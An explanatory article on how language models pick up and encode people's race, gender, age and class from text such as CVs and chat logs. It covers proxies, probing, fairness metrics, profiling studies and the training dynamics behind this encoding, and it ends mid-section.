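# How language models encode people's demographics without being told, and how this affects decisions about them

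## How text about a person becomes a decision

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Organisations use such models to judge people based on text, most visibly in hiring. A 2026 survey by Resume Genius, a company that sells résumé tools, found that 87% of 1,500 US hiring managers and hiring staff used AI somewhere in recruitment, most commonly to screen résumés (58%).

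Text about a person usually contains clues to that person's race, gender, age and class, whether or not anyone has stated them. Language models store much of this information in their internal states, although nobody trained them to do so. Showing that a decision depends on this information requires separate evidence, and so does showing that anyone loses a job because of it.

### From a job application to hidden states

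Oluchi Brennan, an invented applicant, applies for a job as an accounts assistant. Her CV lists a degree, two earlier jobs and a role as captain of a netball club.

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the CV into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives list sizes of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. A common English word such as "degree" usually has its own token. The tokenizer splits rarer words into fragments, and would probably split a name like Oluchi too. The lists come from mostly English text, so words in other languages are split more. In one of the textbook's examples, 16 words of a Spanish recipe became 33 tokens, while the 14 words of the English version became 18.

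The model then replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, anywhere from 12 to 96 or more by Jurafsky and Martin's count. Within a layer, an operation called attention adds to each token's vector a weighted mixture of the vectors of other tokens, and a small network then works on every vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write this in two steps (leaving out some rescaling):

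h′ = hₗ₋₁ + Attn(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here hₗ stands for the vectors after layer l, Attn for attention and MLP for the small network. Each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it, so a trace of the name at the top of the CV can survive to the last layer even if no later step uses it.

The vectors between input and output are the model's hidden states, or representations. They depend on context, so "captain" beside "netball club" gets a different vector from "captain" beside "infantry". In a model that works from left to right, the vector at the final token can draw on every earlier token, so that one vector can summarize the whole application without a field for gender at any step.

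### Two designs for the decision

Some systems have a separate classifier on top of the language model. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, describe an encoder h, which turns a text x into a representation h(x), and a classifier c, which turns the representation into a decision c(h(x)). Their encoder was a small network of an older type, but a large language model can fill the same role. To train c, an engineer needs job applications with known outcomes, such as several thousand old ones marked "interviewed" or "rejected". The language model itself usually changes little or not at all. The simplest classifier multiplies each number in the representation by a weight, adds up the products and accepts the applicant if the total passes a threshold.

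The model learns its weights from past outcomes, so the weights can reflect past injustice. Elazar and Goldberg give the example of a classifier that predicts who would suit a managerial post. If few of the CVs in the managerial category belong to women, the classifier may learn to favour men.

In other systems, an employer gives a general-purpose model a prompt, which is an instruction in ordinary language, and needs no added classifier or past outcomes. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen models job postings and candidate profiles, and told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to a phone screen. The model answers by predicting the next token. Its last hidden state yields a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and with the settings that Gao and colleagues chose, the software outputs the token with the highest score,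 so the decision depends on whether "yes" or "no" scores higher. Because the employer hasn't supplied a record of whom it hired before, any tendency to favour one sort of applicant has to come from the model's training or the wording of the prompt.

### Protected attributes, proxies and the people in a text

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, gender or age, that a decision should not depend on (anti-discrimination statutes have their own lists). A proxy is other information that helps to predict a protected attribute, as Brennan's netball club helps to predict her gender.

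It also matters whose attribute the model infers. The author of a text is the person who wrote it, the subject is the person it describes, and the user is the person talking to a chatbot. In a cover letter, the author and subject are the same. But suppose Brennan's former manager, a man of sixty, writes her a reference, and a young recruiter pastes it into a chatbot and asks for a summary. The manager is the author, Brennan is the subject and the recruiter is the user, and the conversation may hold clues to all three. The manager's prose style may suggest his age, but it gives no information about Brennan's. An author's choice of words can still hold clues about the subject. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work which found that language models used warmer and less achievement-oriented language in reference letters for women than in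 those for men.

### Why deleting the field does not hide the attribute

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) use the term "fairness through unawareness" for deleting race and gender from the form before the system processes it. They consider this remedy ineffective because other features, which they call "redundant encodings", predict the same attributes.

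Some invented figures show how fast the clues add up. Suppose that half of all applicants are women, and that one woman in 20 but only one man in 200 lists a netball club. If an applicant lists one, the odds are ten to one that she is a woman, a probability of about 91%. If the applicant also lists a former employer that is three times as common on women's CVs as on men's, and the two clues are independent within each gender, the odds rise to thirty to one, or about 97%. A page of prose contains many more clues, most of them weaker than these.

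Redaction software removes more than a single field, but it still misses some identifying details. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026), an audit of a CV-sorting tool in actual use, found that the tool's redaction step removed every e-mail address, 87.9% of phone numbers and 96.6% of surnames from 300 test CVs. The surname figure was measured after a repair to the name detector. Before the repair, a middle initial could make the detector miss the whole name, as it did with "Ada K. Lovelace". In some languages, grammar also reveals gender. German job titles often have a masculine and a feminine form, such as *Kaufmann* and *Kauffrau*, and *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) had to neutralise these by rule before testing whether anything subtler in a résumé still predicted gender.

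*Beyond the Name* (2026) points out that names, nationalities and declared languages are discrete items that a rule can find. Cues in free text are harder to find this way. To isolate the effect of free text, the study made 31 variants of each of 20 résumés, changing only the section for additional information and keeping the declared language the same throughout. Apart from a neutral control, each variant contained cues to one of five ethnocultural backgrounds. Some cues were explicit, some were community ties and some were subtle.

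Some proxies are also useful for assessing a candidate. The tool in *Prioritize, Don't Decide* deliberately keeps affiliations, presumably because a recruiter wants to know where somebody has worked or studied. Deleting everything that correlates with race or gender might leave little of the CV to assess.

Researchers use a probe to test whether the remaining clues reach the hidden states. A probe is a small classifier that they train on a finished model's hidden states to predict an attribute such as the applicant's gender. If its predictions beat chance on texts outside its training set, the hidden states contain information about the attribute.

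### Two measures of equal treatment

Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups:

Pr(accept | group A) = Pr(accept | group B)

Equalised odds, which Hardt and colleagues proposed as a better criterion, requires equal rates among the qualified and, separately, among the unqualified:

Pr(accept | group A, qualified) = Pr(accept | group B, qualified)

Pr(accept | group A, unqualified) = Pr(accept | group B, unqualified)

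The two can conflict. In the table, two imaginary systems judge the same 40 applicants, 20 from each group. Group A has 12 qualified applicants and group B has 4.

| System | Group | Qualified accepted | Unqualified accepted | All accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | 10 of 12 (83%) | 0 of 8 (0%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| X | B | 2 of 4 (50%) | 8 of 16 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Y | A | 9 of 12 (75%) | 1 of 8 (12.5%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
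| Y | B | 3 of 4 (75%) | 2 of 16 (12.5%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |

System X satisfies demographic parity because it accepts half of each group. But in group B it does no better than a coin toss, and a qualified applicant has a 50% chance of being accepted, compared with 83% in group A. Hardt and colleagues warn that this can arise naturally when the training data contain few people from one group. System Y satisfies equalised odds but fails demographic parity. A system that made no mistakes would also fail demographic parity, since it would accept 12 people from group A and 4 from group B. Hardt and colleagues see this as another argument against demographic parity.

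Testing for equalised odds requires knowing who was qualified. A lender can look up which borrowers repaid, but in hiring the only record may be an earlier manager's opinion. If that opinion was biased, a system that reproduces it equally faithfully in both groups will still pass the test.

Both measures concern only outcomes. Hardt and colleagues show that a fair process and an unfair one can produce the same joint statistics of the attribute, the true outcome and the prediction, so a test that uses only those statistics cannot always tell them apart. To find out whether a model used someone's race or gender, researchers have to trace that information through the system.

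### Four claims between a clue and unequal treatment

A protected attribute can affect decisions about people through four steps, none of which guarantees the next: the text carries information about the attribute, the model's representation encodes that information, the decision uses it, and people are treated differently as a result.

A text may carry information that the representation loses. An encoder that kept only the length of a CV would lose the netball club, and real encoders also keep some things better than others. Elazar and Goldberg trained a network to predict race directly from tweets, and it was more accurate than a probe on the hidden states of networks they had trained for other tasks. But it is hard to show that a representation has lost information completely. As *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes, a probe's failure is poor evidence that the information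 is absent, and a different probe might find it.

A representation may also encode an attribute that the decision never uses. For example, a representation might consist of two numbers, one for bookkeeping experience and one for gender. A probe would find gender, but a classifier that gives the gender number a weight of zero would return the same answer whatever that number was. Real hidden states are much less tidy, but Barez and colleagues say that they too can contain information left over from earlier processing that later layers never access. *What do your logits know?* (2026) also reports that hidden states contain information beyond what is in the model's next-token predictions. A high probe score therefore doesn't establish whether a decision depended on the attribute.

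A model can use a person's gender or ethnicity without changing the outcome, because the effect is too small. In the audit of the CV sorter, swapping the name on a CV for names with a different perceived gender or ethnic association changed its score by about 0.6 points out of 100 on average, and moved at most one CV in or out of the top priority group. Changing the phone number had a similar effect, so the sorter may be reacting to any edit rather than to gender or ethnicity. Masking affiliations had about twice the effect of swapping names. The institutions on these CVs were invented, so *Prioritize, Don't Decide* treats the affiliation effect as a lower bound for applicants from real, prestigious universities and employers.

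Effects on individuals can also cancel out across a group. Gao and colleagues gave each model 24,024 pairs of profiles, identical except that one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of White Americans. Four of the models released in 2024 or later showed no statistically significant gap in callback rates. Yet every model released in that period gave different answers to the two profiles in at least 547 pairs. Changing the name helped some applicants and hurt others, but the group totals were nearly even, so a test of demographic parity would detect almost no effect.

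Even when a person makes the final decision, they may follow a biased score rather than disregard it. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* cites a résumé-screening experiment in which 528 participants followed the recommendations of simulated, racially biased models up to 90% of the time.

A model can also produce unequal outcomes without using a demographic attribute. A classifier that selects only on bookkeeping experience will accept more men than women if more male than female applicants have that experience, so the number of men and women accepted is not enough to tell whether the classifier also used gender.

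## What writing reveals about a person's demographics

Researchers can test the first of the four claims, that text carries information about a protected attribute, without looking inside a model. They have a reader or a program guess the attribute from the text, then compare the guesses with the truth. The guesses support the claim only if they are more accurate than guesses based solely on how common each group is.

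### Six kinds of cue

| Cue | Example | Whose attribute it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Stated fact | "As a single mother" | The person the statement is about |
| Name | "Oluchi Brennan" at the top of a CV | The bearer: the subject of a CV, the author of a signed post |
| Affiliation | A netball club, volunteering at a mosque | The member, usually the subject |
| Dialect | Singaporean particles such as "lah" | The author |
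| Topic | A question about Linux | The author, unless asking on someone else's behalf |
| Register (formality and phrasing) | "Numerous interpretations" instead of "lots of meanings" | The author |

Names reveal gender much better than age. In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025), GPT models inferred demographics from only the usernames and display names of 263 X accounts. They got gender right 94% of the time but age group only 35% of the time. The names gave only partial clues to race.

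Affiliations and interests can replace a missing name. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to 100 nameless CVs written for jobs in Singapore. Language models then guessed each candidate's ethnicity with F1 scores of 0.925 to 0.997. F1 combines precision (how many of the guesses of a group are right) with recall (how many members of the group the model finds), and a perfect score is 1:

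F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When Tan and colleagues took the hobbies, volunteering and activities away again, one model's score for ethnicity hardly changed. It fell from near-perfect to 0.13 only when they removed the languages too. Languages were therefore enough to reveal ethnicity, but because they were always removed last, the experiment could not show whether the other cues would have been enough without them. *Beyond the Name* kept the declared language constant and found that other cues were often enough. The nine models it tested picked the intended background out of five for 75.7% of the résumés with cues. They were right every time when the cues were explicit. With the subtlest cues, they were right between 8.6% and 69% of the time, depending on the model, where random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

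### How weak cues add up

The earlier netball example combined two cues. The same rule works for any number of independent cues, where each ratio is how many times more common the cue is in one group than in the other:

final odds = starting odds × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × ratio₃

Three cues that are each twice as common in one group as outside it raise even odds of membership to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. But if the group makes up only a tenth of the population, the odds start at 1 to 9 and end at 8 to 9, a probability of 47%. The cues make membership almost five times as probable, but it is still slightly less likely than not.

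Very weak cues can also reveal demographics if there are enough of them. Twelve cues that each have a likelihood ratio of 1.2 turn even odds into about 9 to 1. But multiplying the ratios overstates the evidence when cues overlap. For example, a netball club under "activities" and netball under "hobbies" are practically one cue.

The base rate also affects how to read an accuracy figure. If a group makes up a tenth of the population, someone who always answers "not a member" is right 90% of the time.

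### Author profiling before language models

Programs were inferring demographics from style long before large language models existed. *Automatically Categorizing Written Texts by Author Gender* (Koppel, Argamon and Shimoni, 2002) describes a program that identified the gender of authors of formal texts with about 80% accuracy. The corpus had 566 British books and other documents, with equal numbers by women and men in each genre. To exclude subject matter as far as possible, the program counted function words, such as "the" and "with", and short sequences of parts of speech. This kind of classifier sets a text floor, the accuracy possible from a text's simple surface features without a language model.

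The differences were too small for a reader to notice. In fiction, women used "with" 66.5 times per 10,000 words and men 58.6 times. In a document of the corpus's average length, about 34,000 words, that is roughly 228 uses against 201. The patterns also depended on genre. Men used "the" much more than women in fiction, but about as often as women in non-fiction. When Koppel and colleagues trained the classifier only on fiction, it did barely better than chance on non-fiction, and vice versa. High accuracy on one kind of writing may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy on another, such as CVs.

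From 2013, a series of competitions called PAN gave teams a common test. *Overview of the author profiling task at PAN 2013* (Rangel, Rosso and colleagues, 2013) reports on 21 entries in the first round. According to PAN's *Author Profiling 2013* (2013), the programs had to identify both the gender and the age group of people who wrote on social media. The best English entry got both right for 38.9% of authors, against a baseline of 16.5%. The age groups were 13–17, 23–27 and 33–47, and the gaps between them excluded borderline cases, but the organisers also planned to include adults posing as minors, whose style might mislead a program.

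### Language models as profilers

A pretrained language model needs no labelled examples of men's and women's writing, and it can use general knowledge that word counts miss. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains about waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer was in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

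Staab and colleagues tested how well nine models could guess eight personal attributes from 520 Reddit profiles. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time. It was most accurate on sex (97.8%) and least accurate on income (62.5%). Its accuracy on age was 78.3%, counting guesses within five years as right.

The researchers made the answer key for this test by reading the same posts and recording what they could infer, with the help of search engines and the names of the forums. They kept only labels of which they were at least "quite certain". The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful readers about people who had left readable clues. The figure does not apply to Reddit users in general, still less to job applicants.

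A second test used gender labels from the 2018 PAN competition. GPT-4 correctly inferred the gender of 90.2% of 1,900 Twitter users, half of them women, from 100 tweets each. The best competition entry had reached 82.2%, though on different users.

Removing identifying details from the Reddit posts only partly prevented GPT-4 from inferring personal attributes. After a commercial tool deleted places, dates, ages, organisations and other details, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. Across the attributes that the tool covered, accuracy fell from 85% to 44% on the easiest cases but only from 69% to 62% on the hardest, which depended on indirect clues that such a tool isn't designed to find.

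### Anonymised chatbot logs

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) analysed the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The volunteers also reported information about themselves, so the researchers could check guesses against their answers. Of the 1.24 million messages collected, 34.5% contained personal information, but only 1.5% of those were mainly about the user's age and 0.3% about gender.

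An open-weights model, Llama 3.3 70B, removed messages in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. It then predicted each user's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages. The scores are F1, weighted by group size.

| Attribute | Always guessing the largest group | Conventional classifier | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
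| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Llama did much better than the conventional classifier on country, but only slightly better on age. Some of its success with country came from easy clues, such as Brazilians writing in Portuguese. Place names may also have helped. Zaman and Garimella say in their introduction that they removed named entities, but when describing their method, they say they used the tool that detected them only to audit disclosures.

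Llama's accuracy varied between groups. It correctly identified the gender of 89% of the men but only half of the women, and it did not correctly identify the age group of any of the 59 users aged 45 or over. These rates imply that it was right about gender for roughly 76% of users, while always answering "male" would have been right for 66%. It identified the nationality of about three quarters of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis, and often placed the rest in the United States or Britain.

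Llama's explanations for 600 of its guesses linked technical topics with men, technical skill with Western countries, fluent English with the United States and contemporary interests with youth. These associations fit its errors and may explain them, although a model's explanation may not describe what produced the guess.

When Llama settled on the right gender, it typically did so within the first 5% of a user's history, though the median for women was 20%. The 5% figure is weaker evidence of rapid inference than it seems, because a model that assumed every user was a man until there was evidence otherwise would be right about every man from the first message.

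The histories also contained clues to class. For 212 of the Indian users, Llama predicted education level with a weighted F1 of 0.78 and monthly income with 0.56. The same people's Google searches were less informative about education (0.73) but more informative about income (0.62).

### Guesses from neutral questions

Models may also name a person's demographics when the text contains almost no evidence of them. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 everyday questions without explicit demographic markers, such as how to improve a credit score or what to know before a cruise. They asked each model for the questioner's gender, race, income, education and urban or rural location, with two options for each, and treated any definite answer as a fault.

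GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 nearly always made definite guesses about the questioner's demographics, while GPT-5 almost always declined. The models that answered usually guessed that the questioner was a well-educated, high-income white man living in a city. In the cruise example, a model guessed that the questioner was a woman because it assumed that women like to plan trips in advance.

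The prompt's wording accounts for part of this. The models were told to choose the best option, and "unknown" was not among the options. When Panda and colleagues added it and told the models not to rely on stereotypes, most of the guesses disappeared. They made both changes at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed. However, it was possible to decline to guess even under the original prompt, as GPT-5 did.

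A model that answers "white" to every question is not inferring race from the text. If it can only choose between White and Black, "white" is the better guess for any population with more white people than Black people, so its answer reflects only the starting odds in the odds formula. The text matters only when the guess changes with the question. Guesses about gender did change, and they followed stereotypes. Models tended to attribute questions about software and finance to men, and questions about caregiving and hospitality to women.

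Panda and colleagues also examined whether such guesses influence the answers people get. Three models answered the questions normally, then conditioned on a male user and on a female user. The normal answer was slightly closer to the version for the gender the model had guessed. When GPT-4.1 Mini had guessed "male", for example, the normal answer's average distance was 0.93 from the male version and 0.96 from the female one. They see this as silent personalisation, but the guess may not have affected the answer. A question about mutual funds could lead a model both to guess "male" and, independently, to write the kind of answer it writes for men.

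### Writers who do not fit the pattern

These methods all rely on average patterns, so they should do worse on people who don't fit them. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, studied one such case in detail. Three students in a community-college biology course had answered, by hand, an extra question about what happiness is and whether they were happy. A 45-year-old man wrote about season tickets for ice hockey. A 28-year-old woman wrote about having a home, food and a car. A 17-year-old boy gave the most formal answer, writing that happiness has "numerous interpretations depending on the person" and that he was content but unsure whether he was happy.

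Lee gave six models the three answers and asked them to match each to one of three labels: male 17, female 28 and male 45. Random matching would get a third right on average. In a separate condition, the models estimated the writers' ages without seeing the labels. An estimate for the boy counted as right if it was within three years of 17 or was a range that included 17.

| Model | All matches right | Boy's answer matched correctly | Average stated confidence | Boy's age estimated correctly |
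|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 33 of 36 | 67% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 12 of 17 | 87% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 20 of 40 | 64% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 8 of 42 | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 8 of 42 | 86% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 4 of 42 | 88% | 0% |

The three weakest models usually attributed the boy's answer to an adult, and did so confidently. Claude Fable 5 did well at matching but rarely estimated the age correctly without the labels, so it may have succeeded partly by ruling out the alternatives.

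Context had mixed effects. When Lee added a sentence saying that writers may adapt their style to their audience, as a student does for a teacher, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 63% to 84%, but the three weakest models did not detectably improve. Accurately describing the texts as answers from a community-college biology final lowered Claude Fable 5's score from 94% to 69%.

The models' stated confidence did not reliably show which guesses were wrong. Only Claude Fable 5 gave higher confidence to its correct guesses, and the correlation was weak (0.12). Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o gave higher confidence to their wrong ones. Discarding low-confidence guesses would therefore not reliably protect an unusual writer from wrong guesses.

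Lee presents this as a case study, and it can't provide an error rate for writing in general. It uses three short texts and has no human readers for comparison, and the signed originals are lost. The labels also mix age with gender. In 93 of the 134 sessions where a model misattributed the boy's answer, it chose the 28-year-old woman, so some of these mistakes may be about gender. The age estimates avoid that problem, but they were scored strictly, with a single guess of 21 counted as wrong. Formality may still be a useful clue to age. A rule that formal writers are older could be right about most texts even if it is wrong about this one, which Lee used because it goes against the pattern.

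### Predicting a group and predicting a stereotype

A model can also achieve high accuracy by recognising stereotypes. Tan and colleagues say they deliberately drew their cues from common stereotypes, such as baking for women and building computers for men. If a model labels the baker's CV "female", the label matches the gender the CV's writers intended, but there is no real applicant to check it against. The CVs in *Beyond the Name* were also constructed. Both studies show that models recognise these associations, but neither shows how often the associations hold among real applicants.

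A model can misidentify part of a group even when it relies on a real association. Suppose that 70 of every 100 people who ask about Linux are men. If a model has only that cue, it is most accurate when it always answers "man", but it then misidentifies all 30 women. More cues would help, but women whose other interests are also typical of men would still be the most likely to be misidentified, much like the women in the ChatGPT logs.

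A wrong guess can still affect a decision. A system that marked down applicants it classified as women would harm a man it misclassified because he bakes, and it might not mark down a woman who builds computers.

The labels limit what these scores can show. Koppel and colleagues, Zaman and Garimella, and Panda and colleagues all used two genders, so no one could be labelled non-binary. Other labels are guesses, as in *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias*, where Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020) used software to estimate Twitter users' race from their profile photos, then grouped the estimates into white and non-white. In their English tweets, a racial slur was more typical of accounts labelled white, whereas earlier work that inferred race from the tweets themselves had associated it with Black authors. If a label comes from the words in a text, a classifier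 that predicts it well may only have learned the rule that produced the label.

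## Why a model trained on text picks up demographics nobody labelled

Demographic cues in a text can reach a model's hidden states in at least four ways. First, information about who is writing helps a model predict the next word. Second, words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Third, features that a network learns for some other task may also predict gender or age. Fourth, a network may pass on information from its input that its task doesn't require. Several of these can happen at once. Researchers have tested some of them by changing how a model is trained, though mostly on artificial data.

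### What it is worth to know the author's group

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If p is one half, the loss is 1 bit, and if p is one eighth, the loss is 3 bits. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) explains that the lowest average loss any model can reach is the entropy H, which is the average loss when the model's probabilities are the true ones.

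Let W be the next word, C the text so far and Z the author's group. The expected saving from knowing the group is called the conditional mutual information:

I(W; Z | C) = H(W | C) − H(W | C, Z)

The saving is zero only if the group makes no difference to the next word once the context is known.

Suppose that authors must choose between two words. Group A uses the first with probability 0.8 and group B with probability 0.2, the groups are the same size, and the text so far gives no hint of the group. Without Z, both words have a probability of 0.5, so the choice costs 1 bit to predict. With Z, it costs

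−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits

Nobody tells the model the group, but it may be able to guess from earlier words. If it guesses group A, and such guesses are right 90% of the time, the probability of the first word is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the expected loss is about 0.83 bits. The guess saves 0.17 of the 0.28 bits that knowing the group would save.

The savings grow with the length of the text. Over 100 such choices, each independent of the others within a group, the expected loss is 100 bits for a model that ignores the group and 72.2 bits for one that knows it from the start. A model that infers the group as it reads can reach 73.2 bits or less, because knowing in advance which of two equally likely groups applies lowers the expected loss by at most 1 bit in total. Training therefore strongly rewards inferring the group, though a model that already does so would gain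 almost nothing from a label.

Real differences between groups are usually much smaller. For example, women used "with" slightly more often than men in the British fiction that Koppel and colleagues studied, but knowing the author's gender would save only about 0.6 bits on that word over a document of average length. The gender of the person described can matter much more. If the first pronoun in a reference for Oluchi Brennan is "she", a model that gives "she" and "he" equal probabilities has a loss of 1 bit on it, while one that gives "she" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of only 0.15 bits.

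The derivation doesn't imply that a model has a separate variable for gender. Riechers and colleagues show that an optimal predictor needs to distinguish two contexts only if they lead to different predictions about later text. Tracking topic, dialect and formality might be enough to make those distinctions, and a probe could then recover gender from the combination.

### Tests of the prediction mechanism

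The best evidence comes from artificial data, where researchers know the hidden source of every sequence. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on sequences from a random process with three hidden states that never appeared in the data. They calculated what an ideal observer would believe about the hidden state after each sequence, and found that a linear formula could recover these beliefs from the network's activations. The fit improved gradually during training.

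In a second process, some contexts had the same next-token probabilities but different probabilities for later tokens. The distances between the network's representations closely followed the distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95), and followed those between the next-token probabilities much less closely (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept information that it didn't need to predict the next token.

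Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, identify two ways a model can learn features that don't help it predict the next word. First, later positions can use information from earlier ones through attention, so training can favour storing information that will be useful later. After "netball" in Brennan's CV, the next word may be "club" whatever her gender, but her gender could help to predict a pronoun further on. Second, the network applies the same weights at every position, so it tends to repeat a calculation everywhere if it is useful somewhere. When Rofin and colleagues blocked each route during training on two toy tasks, probes recovered the features less well. This is causal evidence, but for features such as the most frequent token so far, not for demographics.

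*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing whether models infer a text's source because they need to. The researchers generated texts from 32 artificial grammars, each defined by five two-way choices. They trained some models with labels for these choices at the start of about half the texts and others with no labels, then tested all of them without labels. Given the first five tokens of a text, models trained without labels completed it grammatically 81% of the time, while models trained with all five labels never did. Given 25 tokens, both succeeded more than 80% of the time. Training with labels also made the grammar harder for probes to recover from short prompts, but the gap largely disappeared with longer ones. The models trained without labels had apparently learned to infer the source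 from less text.

Demographic groups overlap far more than these grammars do, and the evidence from real authors is less direct. *Comparing Pre-trained Human Language Models* (Soni, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2024) reports perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average loss in bits, on Facebook posts. Perplexity was 36.39 for a model without information about the author and 28.24 for one that also used the author's earlier posts, a reduction in loss of about 0.37 bits per token. But earlier posts also reveal a person's favourite topics and phrasing, so this doesn't show how much of the reduction came from age or gender. When the researchers also trained the second model to predict the author's age, perplexity rose to 31.77, perhaps because the two objectives conflicted.

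### How word statistics become geometry

Before today's models, programs commonly used word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it. Suppose that in a small corpus "Emma" occurs nine times near "she" and once near "he", "James" once near "she" and nine times near "he", and "netball" eight times near "she" and twice near "he". Each pair of counts can serve as a vector, and cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

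cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

"Netball" has a similarity of 0.99 with "Emma" but only 0.35 with "James", even though nobody has labelled either name or the sport. Real embeddings work on the same principle but condense counts for thousands of neighbouring words.

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) made the social consequences of this well known. In the embeddings it examined, John was to "computer programmer" as Mary was to "homemaker". A search engine that used the embeddings could rank John's web page above Mary's for a computer science query, even if the pages differed only in those names. The direction from "softball" to "football" also sorted occupations partly by gender, although neither word refers to gender.

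Caliskan and colleagues (2017) developed a general test of such associations, which *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019) describes. For a name w, the test compares two averages:

association(w) = average cos(w, pleasant words) − average cos(w, unpleasant words)

Researchers found that European-American names were more strongly associated with pleasantness than African-American names. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) reached a similar result with words for positive and negative emotions. Both sets of names were closer to the positive words than to the negative ones, but the gap was larger for European-American names. Men's and women's names showed no clear difference.

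These associations reflect stereotypes as well as facts about each group. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) compared the gender associations of occupations with women's share of the jobs and with people's ratings of how stereotypically male or female the jobs were. The associations correlated with both, but in a joint regression they followed the stereotypes more closely. A model can therefore learn from its corpus what people say about a group as well as how members of the group write.

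Large language models compute a new vector for each context, but word statistics still appear to shape those vectors. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) predicted how models arrange concepts such as months and places from how often pairs of words occur together, and found the predicted patterns in both embeddings and transformers. The patterns survived large changes to the pair frequencies because many words contribute to them. If gender works the same way, deleting a few obvious pairs such as "she" and "nurse" from a corpus would leave most of the pattern intact. But the evidence for demographics is correlational, including the match between the open model OLMo's corpus and its representations of users.

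### Features learned for another task

A network trained for one task may learn features that also reveal other information. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, call this overlearning. They trained a small text classifier to predict the star ratings of Yelp reviews, then trained a second network to identify which of 137 users had written each review, using only the classifier's last hidden layer. The second network was right 33% of the time, whereas always guessing the most common author would have been right 16% of the time. The ratings were almost uncorrelated with who wrote the reviews.

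The hidden layer of a classifier that predicted Twitter users' ages revealed even more about who they were. The second network used it to identify which of 151 users had written a tweet for 38% of tweets, compared with 7% for the baseline. But each user presumably had a single age label, so the classifier may have learned to recognise individual users because that helped it predict their ages.

Song and Shmatikov ran a cleaner test with face classifiers, training a network to recognise gender from faces of only one race. When they later showed it faces of four races, race could be predicted from its hidden layer with 61% to 62% accuracy, about the same as after training on all four and well above the 43% baseline. Race never varied in the original training set, so it could not have been correlated with the gender labels. The network had either learned general features of faces or passed on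 enough of the image for race to remain detectable.

Training can also lead a network to encode an attribute because it correlates with the labels. If men wrote 80% of the CVs in a "managerial" category and women wrote 80% of an equally large "other" category, a classifier could get 80% of its answers right from gender alone. If each category had equal numbers of men and women, gender alone would not help. Elazar and Goldberg varied this balance in their training data and found more leakage when it was uneven, which is direct causal evidence that correlated labels increase the encoding of demographic attributes.

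### Information that survives without being useful

Transformers may keep information about their input even if training gives them no reason to. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in the usual left-to-right design with random starting weights, two different prompts give different hidden states at the last token with probability 1. This holds before training and after any finite number of training steps, under mild assumptions about the network and the training procedure. In billions of comparisons on six models, no two prompts shared a state. The paper also presents an algorithm that can reconstruct a prompt exactly from the hidden states at all its positions.

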